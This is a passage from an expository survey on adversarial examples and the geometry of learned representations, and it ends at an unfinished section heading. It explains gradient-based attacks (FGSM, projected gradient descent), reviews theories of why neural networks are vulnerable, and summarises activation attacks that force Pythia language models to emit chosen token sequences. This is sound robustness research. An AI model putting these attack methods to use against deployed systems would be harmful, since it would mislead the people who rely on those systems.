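# Adversarial examples and the geometry of learned representations: does compression create exploitable directions?

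## Adversarial examples, representations and three kinds of dimension

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that the right answer stays the same, yet a machine-learning model now gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph altered to fool a neural network, which is a stack of layers that each multiply their input by learned numbers (weights) and apply a simple nonlinear function. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered and named the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network choose a wrong label. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data.

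*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that after more than a decade of work, no network is nearly as robust as human vision. Researchers do not agree on the cause. One family of explanations starts from compression. A network has to represent a complex world with a limited list of numbers, and what it loses or forces to overlap may leave directions that an attacker can exploit. Other explanations do not involve compression. Distinguishing between them requires some vocabulary and geometry.

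### How small a change

Researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, because without a limit the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If the input is a list of numbers x, the attacker may change it to x + δ for any δ whose size is at most the budget ε. Two norms are common measures of size. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget can alter every pixel value at once, provided that each changes by at most ε.

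Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The usual budget is an L-infinity change of 8/255, so each value can move by up to about 0.031, or 3 per cent of its range. An image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3 colours), and if all of them move by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is still small compared with the distance between two images of random pixels, which is typically about 22.6.

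An attack succeeds if the model's answer changes while the true class does not. A targeted attack must also produce a particular wrong answer. For photographs, researchers don't check the true class of each altered image; they assume that changes within a small budget preserve it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption in part by using an artificial task in which a formula gives the true class after any change.

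Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever change an attacker makes within the budget. Nobody can search every allowed change, so published figures come from the strongest attacks tried, and a better attack could only lower them. Robust accuracy can be far below ordinary accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network that classifies 94.78 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.

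Random changes are far less harmful than designed ones. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and accuracy was still 51 per cent. Designed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, which is why researchers are interested in geometry.

### Following the gradient

Anyone who has the network's weights can easily find a bad direction. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attacker can compute it in a single pass with the same procedure that training uses.

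Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

If an input has three pixel values, the gradient of the loss is (2, −1, 0.5) and the L-infinity budget is 0.03, the attack raises the first and third values by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03. To a first approximation, the loss increases by 0.03 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.105. The sizes of the gradient's entries don't affect the step, because an L-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately and every coordinate can move by the full 0.03. An L2 budget limits the total length of the step, so moving one coordinate leaves less for the others, and the best step is along the gradient.

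For a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the pixels, this single step is the most damaging change the budget permits. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the digits before the attack and 99 per cent after it. Their budget of 0.25 was large, but the original digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones.

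In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can fail to find an adversarial example. Projected gradient descent repeats the method in small steps. Each step moves the input a little along the sign of the gradient, returns any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value to that limit, and recomputes the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for using this attack as a general test, with many restarts from random points within the ε limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark.

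A local search like this could easily get stuck at a mediocre solution. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that the attack seldom misses points with much higher loss that gradients could reach. The endpoints lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. Some of that spread may come from the random starting points, but it is still a difficulty for any explanation that allows only a few adversarial directions around each image.

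### From pixels to class scores

Each layer of a network computes a vector of numbers from the input, called the layer's representation of the input and written h. In a typical classifier, the final layer has one learned vector w for each class. A class's score is the dot product of its w with the previous layer's h (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The model predicts the class with the highest score. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a representation of 512 numbers.

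Two classes j and k tie wherever their vectors have the same dot product with h, which is to say wherever (w_k − w_j) · h = 0. The points that satisfy this equation form a flat surface, the decision boundary between the two classes, and the difference w_k − w_j is its normal, the direction at right angles to it. (Many classifiers also add a constant to each score, which shifts the surface without tilting it.)

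A two-dimensional example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the cat vector is (1, 0), the dog vector is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of a cat has the representation (2, 0.5). Cat scores 2 and dog scores 1.6. The shortest path to a tie follows dog minus cat, (−0.4, 0.8), which raises the dog score while lowering the cat score. It has length 0.45 and ends at (1.8, 0.9), where both classes score 1.8. Moving the same distance along the dog vector raises dog to about 2.05 but also raises cat to about 2.27, because the two vectors point partly in the same direction.

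The attacker can change h only by changing pixels, and the layers carry that change forward. A short route in the representation therefore helps the attacker only if some small change to the pixels produces it.

### Features, angles and the room in high dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as fur, a vertical edge, or the language of a sentence. Szegedy and colleagues found early evidence against the idea that each coordinate of a representation stands for one feature. They picked random directions in a representation, collected the images that scored highest along each, and found that these images had as much in common as those that scored highest on a single coordinate.

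Researchers now commonly model a feature as a direction, and a representation as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This working hypothesis has good support, since adding or removing one of these directions changes a model's output in the expected way. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features are exceptions because they take up more than one dimension.

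The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how much their directions overlap. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Whatever those lengths are, the cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If two features have directions with a cosine of 0.1, a unit of one adds 0.1 to the reading of the other. Only orthogonal directions avoid this, and a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions.

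In high dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. If the directions are vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, without changing the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and it averages 0 because positive and negative values are equally likely. The typical size is 0.58 in three dimensions but about 0.044 in 512 dimensions, which corresponds to an angle two or three degrees off a right angle.

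The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the same fact in terms of volume, showing that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its equatorial plane, whichever direction is chosen as north. By its formula, less than 0.02 per cent of a 512-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies more than 0.2 from that plane. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of angles between random directions, including the most extreme angles.

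So many nearly orthogonal directions fit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, says the number grows exponentially with the dimension. This is right for very large dimensions but somewhat unreliable at the sizes real networks use, because keeping every pair in a large set within a tolerance is much harder than keeping a typical pair within it. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) applied the standard guarantee, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to 768 dimensions and obtained only 13 directions with pairwise cosines between −1/3 and 1/3, even though 768 exactly orthogonal directions exist. Based on simulations, Luisto estimates that between 1,000 and 100,000 directions are achievable even with cosines between −0.1 and 0.1.

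Trained networks also don't arrange their directions at random. *Representational Capacity* (2026) estimates that random vectors would supply only about 277 sufficiently orthogonal directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, and concludes that training finds much tighter arrangements. In GPT-2, an older language model, the vectors are more closely aligned than random ones would be. Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 between the vectors for different word pieces, whereas random directions would typically give 0.036. The 1/√d rule is therefore a baseline, and each network's departure from it has to be measured.

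### Three kinds of dimension

Input dimension is the number of coordinates in the raw input. It is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Doubling the width and height of a picture quadruples its input dimension, even though the subject stays the same.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data actually vary. Cats differ in pose, colour and lighting, but almost no arbitrary setting of 3,072 pixel values looks like a cat or anything else recognisable. Researchers can estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring images, because the number of neighbours within a radius r grows roughly as r to the power d when the data have d dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet in *The Intrinsic Dimension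 of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). When they checked the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, it gave about ten.

These estimates depend heavily on the method used. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, get values from about 18 to 33 for CIFAR-10 cats, depending on the estimator. They also cite newer methods, based on image-generating diffusion models, that give 66 to 152 for single handwritten digits, where a neighbour-distance method gives 13 or 14. Even the high estimates are far below the 784 pixels of a digit image, so there is clearly a gap between input and intrinsic dimension, although its exact size is uncertain.

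Input dimension and intrinsic dimension also have different effects in experiments. When Pope and colleagues enlarged artificial images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, a network needed about as many training examples as before, but when they raised the intrinsic dimension, it needed more. That result concerns learning, and explanations of adversarial examples disagree about whether vulnerability to attack depends on input dimension or intrinsic dimension.

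Representation dimension is the number of coordinates in a layer's representation, and the network's designer chooses it. ResNet-18 has a 512-dimensional representation. That is roughly 300 times smaller than the input dimension of an ImageNet picture and about half the number of classes, but about twelve times larger than Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of intrinsic dimension. Whether 512 dimensions are too few therefore depends on which of these numbers we compare them with.

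### Three things called compression

"Compression" is just as ambiguous. It can mean representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explicitly calls this compression. It explains that rare features can share space with little interference because they seldom occur together, while frequent features tend to get directions that overlap less with others.

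It can also mean low-rank weights. A weight matrix with hundreds of rows and columns may respond strongly along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. This doesn't require a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues report that weight decay, a routine training penalty on large weights, produces it on its own.

Compression can also mean discarding input detail, so that different inputs end up with the same representation. Every classifier has to do some of this, since two photographs of the same cat in different light should get the same label.

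These don't always occur together. A layer that stored ten features at exact right angles in 512 dimensions would have no overlap between them, but it would discard almost all the information in the picture. Discarding detail can even protect a network, because an attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel that the network ignores. The claim that compression causes adversarial examples is therefore several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another or even count against it.

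### What an attack needs

A trained model's concept of "cat" amounts to a region of input space, or a direction in a representation, that fits the training data. The relationships among real cats are richer, and include how one animal resembles another, which differences matter, and what would turn a cat into something else. The model's concept and the real one nearly always agree on ordinary photographs, so ordinary test scores do not reveal the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village because it is convincing on natural data but not in regions of input space where natural data do not occur.

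An attack needs an input that the model gets wrong and that is close to an ordinary input. A model that labels television static "cat" is making an error, but static is too far from any photograph for that error to be useful in an attack. The rival views differ over where these nearby errors come from.

High-dimensional input may be enough to cause adversarial examples, because thousands of tiny changes can add up to one large change in a score. Or training may leave the network unconstrained in directions along which natural images hardly vary, so its behaviour there is accidental. Stevinson and colleagues point to superposition, in which features share too few dimensions and each adds a false signal (interference) to the readings of others. Another compression account is that low-rank weights make a network oversensitive along a few directions. Models that measure similarity by angle may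 be unable to represent some relationships, however long they train. Attacks may instead use real patterns in the data that predict the label but that people cannot see, in which case the geometry is not at fault. Salvatore and colleagues argue that learned concepts cover far more inputs than human ones do, so every image lies close to every concept.

Several of these could be true together. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so a vulnerable network without superposition would not refute their account, but it would limit how much of the problem the account can explain.

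## The view that high-dimensional input is enough

If high-dimensional input is enough to cause adversarial examples, compression isn't needed to explain them. Even a network with enough dimensions to represent every feature at right angles to the others would be vulnerable to small attacks, because an image has thousands of pixel values and the attacker can change all of them. The arguments for this view draw on the arithmetic of weighted sums and on counterintuitive facts about high-dimensional geometry. The geometric argument is more ambitious because it covers all classifiers, not only neural networks.

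### Thousands of small changes

The gradient of a linear classifier's score, w · x, is simply w. The one-step attack, which is the most damaging change within an L-infinity budget of ε, therefore shifts the score by

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|).

Goodfellow and colleagues write the shift as εmn, where ε is the budget, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a fixed budget, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

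A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314) and weights of size 0.01, changing one input shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but changing them all to match the signs of the weights shifts it by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the score shifts by about 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.017. The aligned change shifts the score about 55 times as much as a typical random change of the same size.

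This explains why noise does so little harm and why it is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel, and their one-step attack still fooled it 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels, reduced this to 17.9 per cent.

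Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for high-dimensional input to make them vulnerable. Designers build these networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and an attack that assumes linearity works well on the networks.

The weakness of this argument is that it doesn't establish how far ahead the correct class was, and a shift of 0.96 changes the prediction only if it exceeds that lead. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that whether a small L-infinity change carries an input across a linear boundary depends on the distance to that boundary. The lead can also grow with the number of pixels, as the attack's effect does. Suppose two classes differ on average by 0.1 in every pixel value, always in the direction of that pixel's weight. Their average scores then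 differ by 0.1 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 3.07. A boundary halfway between them leaves a lead of 1.54 on each side, which is more than the attack's 0.96. The attack would still fall short with a million pixels, since both numbers grow in proportion to n. Extra dimensions help the attack only if the difference between the classes grows more slowly than the sum of the weights, for instance because a few pixels carry most of the real signal while the classifier puts weight on all of them.

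The linear argument is therefore about how a model distributes its weights over many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that stay constant around each training image and still separate the classes. Having many pixels does not rule out such functions, but ordinary training does not require them.

In one small direct test, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) trained digit classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, which makes the weights smaller. Accuracy under the one-step attack showed no clear pattern, although the networks did differ in how confident they were in their answers to attacked digits. This is only weak evidence against the linear explanation, because shrinking all the weights shrinks the leads as well as the shifts.

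### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The geometric argument is easiest to see in an artificial problem. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere each point came from. Checking whether a vector's length is above, say, 1.15 separates the two spheres perfectly.

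They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, where it made no errors. They then ran projected gradient descent, but returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so each altered point kept its true class and remained an ordinary data point. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. That is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

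The explanation is concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds a modest share of the points lies close to almost all the others. Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the inner sphere wrong, and we want to place those errors as far as possible from everything else. An isoperimetric theorem, which relates the size of a region to the size of its surroundings, shows that the best choice is a single round cap at one pole. By the 1/√d rule, a random point's coordinate along the axis through that pole has a typical size of 1/√500, or about 0.045, and is nearly normally distributed. The top 1 per cent of a normal distribution starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.104. Most other points are near the equator, so they have to move only about 0.10 to reach the cap. On a sphere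 in three dimensions, by contrast, a cap with 1 per cent of the area stays within 12 degrees of the pole, and a typical point is far from it.

In general, if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, but Gilmer and colleagues measured the distances from a million sampled points to actual caps and found that the formula fits closely as it stands. Nothing about the classifier appears in it except the accuracy.

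Better accuracy only slightly increases a classifier's distance from its errors. With one error in a million, the formula gives a distance of 0.21, so a classifier has to make 10,000 times fewer errors to double that distance.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks, using three designs and five sizes of training set. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theorem's upper limit. On this dataset, the networks were about as robust as any classifier with their error rate could be, and how they represented the points made hardly any difference. This is probably the best evidence for the view that high-dimensional input is enough.

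But the theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. One of the three designs, a "quadratic network" whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary when it had an unlimited supply of new training points. It then had no adversarial examples, even though the input still had 500 dimensions. When the same design was trained on one million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. On a typical point these errors cancel out, but an attacker can look for a point where they do not. High dimension explains why even a tiny error rate leaves typical points close to an error, but not why the classifier makes errors.

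### From spheres to images

Later theorems relaxed the assumption that the data lie on a sphere. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extended the result to any input space with concentration of measure. A more recent theorem of this kind, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), proves that image networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

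Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They made two assumptions about a class of images. The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to it, and its images are spread out enough that their probability density never exceeds some number U. (U is 1 if they fill the whole cube evenly and larger if they crowd together.) Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of another class, with probability at least

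1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97 per cent. A change of length 1 is tiny for a CIFAR-10 image, less than the 1.74 the usual budget allows.

The guarantee depends heavily on U, however. If a class used only the darker half of each pixel's range, a mild restriction compared with looking like a cat, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072. The formula would then guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 18, which is longer than the typical distance between two random images of that kind. The result is also weak for L-infinity attacks on the cube. Even when U is 1, the formula gives a negative number at 8/255, the most common budget, so it does not cover that case. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version that helps when a class occupies a very small part of the cube, but they also show that their proof is not the main source of the weakness.

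Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed, more realistically, that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into a picture that changes only gradually as the numbers change. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and no class has more than half of the images, a change of length 2L is enough to alter the classifier's answer for more than 80 per cent of the images. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so this change becomes smaller relative to the image as d grows.

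The d in this theorem is the number of ways in which the images vary, not the number of pixels. The result therefore supports a view based on intrinsic dimension, under which doubling a picture's resolution should change nothing.

Fawzi and colleagues also compared their limit with real networks. For a CIFAR-10 generator with 100 random inputs, the theorem implies that changes no longer than a tenth of the image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Standard networks failed at changes of about one five-thousandth of the image's length, which makes them roughly 500 times more fragile than the theorem requires. An adversarially trained network was still about 50 times more fragile. Some of this gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 500.

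### Counting bits in language models

A related argument compares the size of the input with the size of the output. A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten classes, which is about 3.3 bits of information. Under the usual perturbation budget, an attacker can set each of the image's 3,072 pixel values to any of 17 levels, which is about 12,500 bits. With so many possible perturbations and so few classes, every class's region should come close to any given image.

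Language models are a better way to test this than images, because researchers can vary the input and output sizes more easily. These models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and their first layer turns each token into a vector of numbers, its activations. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) let an attacker add any vector to the activations of the first few tokens and try to force the model to continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. Researchers can increase the input size by attacking more tokens and the output size by choosing a longer target sequence.

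The longest sequence that the attacker could force about half the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked. In the Pythia-1.4B model, one token's activations are 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. By controlling them, the attacker could dictate about 128 output tokens. Each output token is chosen from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and so carries 15.6 bits, which makes about 2,000 bits in total. The attacker therefore needed about 16 bits of input for each bit of output. Across five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this ratio stayed between about 15 and 25.

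Fort also tried replacing whole tokens in the smallest Pythia model. This was far weaker than attacking activations, since it took about eight input tokens to force a single output token. But a token carries far fewer bits than its activations do, and per bit the two attacks were within a factor of three of each other (8.3 against 21.7). Fort took these results as support for the dimension hypothesis and as a sign that restricting all input to a limited vocabulary is a strong defence.

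The regularity is impressive, but its relevance to adversarial examples is unclear. Fort's changes had no size limit, so the attacker could replace the activations outright instead of altering them slightly. The ratio also was not constant across all models. It was 49 for Phi-1, a model from another family, and the attacker controlled fewer tokens with Pythia-2.8B than with Pythia-1.4B, even though Pythia-2.8B has longer activation vectors.

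A more basic difficulty is that a count of bits cannot explain why adversarial training makes one CIFAR-10 classifier much more robust than another, since all of them have the same 3,072 inputs and ten outputs. Fort allows for this by assuming that adversarial training probably changes the ratio. But the ratio depends on what the network has learned, so it then needs an explanation itself.

### Real images are not spread out

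Most of these theorems assume data that fill their space fairly evenly, and photographs do not. Shafahi and colleagues showed why this matters by enlarging the images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Replacing each pixel with a two by two block of identical pixels raises the input dimension from 784 to 3,136 but leaves the digits the same. They proved that the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier exactly doubles. The L2 norm of the images also doubles, so the enlarged digits are no harder to defend than the originals.

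The linear argument gives the same answer for L-infinity attacks. A classifier can divide each weight equally among the four copies of a pixel. The sum of the absolute weights then stays the same, and so does the largest shift an attacker can cause.

In their experiments, ordinary networks did become easier to fool as the digits grew. Adversarially trained networks, though, behaved as the theorem predicts, tolerating changes about twice as long each time the width and height doubled. Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 3,136-dimensional digits with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of inputs (3,072) and the same number of classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

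Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a classifier can be robust to L2 changes of size ε only if at least one class is concentrated. A class is concentrated if nearly all of its images lie in a region of exponentially small volume, at most a constant times exp(−nε), where n is the number of input dimensions. Despite the similar name, this is almost the opposite of "concentration of measure". Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere show strong concentration of measure but are not concentrated in this sense.

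That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that few images of one class lie within 2ε of the region where another class is concentrated. When both conditions hold, a robust classifier always exists. Roughly, it assigns to each class the region where that class is concentrated plus a margin of width ε, and the margins of different classes rarely overlap.

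Pal and colleagues give an example that again uses the sphere. One class is packed tightly around a pole, and the other is spread evenly over everything more than 0.1 away. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing, and a single flat cut separates the classes robustly even though the dimension is as high as before. Both theorems are correct, but they describe different kinds of data, and we need to know which kind photographs are. Pal and colleagues infer that photographs are probably concentrated, since people recognise them robustly, but their proof gives no general method for finding the robust classifier.

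Concentration of measure makes attacks unavoidable only if every region that holds, say, 1 per cent of the images is close to nearly all the rest. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) searched real image collections for regions that hold the required share of images but have few others within the distance an attack can move an image. A classifier that made all its mistakes inside such a region would be robust almost everywhere else. In most settings, the regions found showed that the best existing models were much less robust than concentration allows.

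Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by considering only regions on one side of a flat cut. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found that concentration would allow an imperfect classifier to be more than 93 per cent robust, up from an earlier estimate of about 82 per cent. Standard networks are about 0 per cent robust. By this estimate, concentration accounts for less than 7 percentage points of the failure, and some of that is error that would occur without an attack.

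Gilmer and colleagues had already noticed a gap of this kind on MNIST. They constructed a region that contained 1 per cent of the digits and was at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with a similar error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the close match between networks and the theorem on the spheres does not carry over even to handwritten digits.

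### What defenders can say

These measurements show only that a suitable error region exists. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that finding a classifier with that error region may be much harder, or even infeasible. The 93 per cent may also be too high, because the search ignores what the images show, and a real classifier's errors cannot be placed freely. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any realistic limit has to take the labels into account. Even then, the vulnerability would depend on how classes are arranged and how networks learn them, so high-dimensional input would not be enough to explain it.

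Shafahi and colleagues have a different answer to the objection that images occupy almost none of the cube. Adding a little random noise to every image gives the set of noisy images a nonzero volume, so their theorem applies to it. This is correct but does not help much, because the noisy images still fill a tiny fraction of the cube. U therefore remains enormous, and the guaranteed attack is correspondingly large.

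The evidence better supports a weaker version of the view, that extra input dimensions may matter because of what training does with them. The enlarged digits were no harder to defend in principle, but ordinary training handled them worse. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2018) turns the main objection to the view into an argument for vulnerability. It argues that complex classifiers can succeed only because real data occupy few dimensions, and that the data therefore leave the classifiers unconstrained in all the others.

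## The view that networks are unconstrained away from the data

Training lowers a network's loss on the training images but does not constrain how the network responds to inputs unlike them. Natural images vary in perhaps a few dozen independent ways, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so most directions in input space are off-data directions, along which natural images hardly vary. A network can be very sensitive to changes in these directions without making more mistakes on natural images, and an attacker can then cause a wrong answer with a small change to the image. If this is right, vulnerability depends on the gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension of the data.

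### A tilted boundary

The simplest version comes from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Suppose inputs are points (x, y) in a plane, but all natural data lie on the horizontal axis, where y is 0. One class sits at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A linear classifier computes the score

x cos θ + y sin θ

and picks the class by its sign. Its boundary is a line through the origin, tilted by θ from the vertical. On the data the score is just x cos θ, which has the same sign as x for any tilt below 90 degrees, so every one of these classifiers is perfect on natural data, old or new.

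The classifiers differ in how close their boundaries are to the data. The distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is cos θ, which is 1 with no tilt, 0.5 at 60 degrees, 0.087 at 85 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees. The shortest attack is at right angles to the boundary. With no tilt, it moves the point along the axis towards the other class, but at 89 degrees it moves the point almost perpendicular to the axis, to about (0.9997, −0.017), which is still far from the other class.

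In a plane, random noise would also cross such a close boundary, though in thousands of dimensions it rarely would.

Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the decision boundary usually changes how some points are classified, but the number can be very small. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case with two directions, in which the variance along the direction of tilt is a millionth of the variance along the other. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2 per cent of points, while their typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

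Training can produce a tilted boundary even when an upright one would do as well, and Tanay and Griffin attributed this to overfitting. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s under seven strengths of regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting individual examples too closely. With the strongest regularisation, the weight vector was about 4 degrees from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. With the weakest, it was about 83 degrees away, test error was higher, and attacks were barely visible and looked like noise. The boundary tilted along directions in which the digits varied a little, but never along directions with no variance, because those cannot help to fit a training example. Tanay and Griffin suggested that something similar happens in deep networks.

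### Codimension

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) asked how much harder robust classification becomes as the number of off-data directions grows. This number, called the codimension, is n − k when the data have k dimensions and the input has n. A robust classifier has to be right on the data and everywhere within a distance ε of them. That region is an n-dimensional tube around the data, much as the insulation around a thin wire is three-dimensional although the wire is effectively one-dimensional.

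Adversarial training teaches the network to give the correct label within a ball of radius ε around each training image. These balls can cover all the data and still miss nearly all of the tube of points within ε of the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two parallel flat squares, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart, one for each class. In any number of dimensions, a grid of 450 training points puts every point of the squares within 1 unit of a training point. But by their formula, in n dimensions the balls of radius 1 fill at most about 3.5/n of the tube of radius 1, which is 3.5 per cent in 100 dimensions and 0.7 per cent in 500.

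Covering the tube with balls takes a number of training points that grows at least as fast as (n − k) to the power k/2, because a ball reaches its full height only directly above its own training point. Half a unit to the side, it reaches only 0.87. This gap matters when there are many off-data directions, because the volume of the tube within a height h of the data grows as h to the power n − k. With 98 off-data directions, less than a millionth of the tube lies below a height of 0.87, so almost all of it is near the outer edge, where the balls have narrowed to almost nothing.

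A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, needs far fewer training examples than the ball method. Take an input at height ε above one square, with the nearest training point of its class a distance δ to the side. The input is √(ε² + δ²) from that training point and at least 2 − ε from the other square. The ball method requires the distance to the training point to be at most 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²). Nearest neighbour only requires that distance to be smaller than the distance to the other square, which allows δ up to 2√(1 − ε). The number of points needed to cover a k-dimensional surface grows as 1/δ to the power k, so the ball method needs at least 2 to the power k/2 times as many training examples, which is about 1,000 times as many for 20-dimensional data.

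The theorem assumes that the trained network may do anything outside the balls, which is pessimistic, since real networks carry some of what they learn beyond them. But experiments on the two squares showed the predicted pattern. Adversarially trained networks became easier to attack as the codimension grew, and with 6,498 training points they were still less robust than nearest neighbour with 450. Nearest neighbour's advantage is less clear on real digits. It classified 78 per cent correctly under changes of up to 0.5 per pixel that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero. But those changes were designed against the network, and an attack designed for nearest neighbour did fool it.

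### The dimpled manifold model

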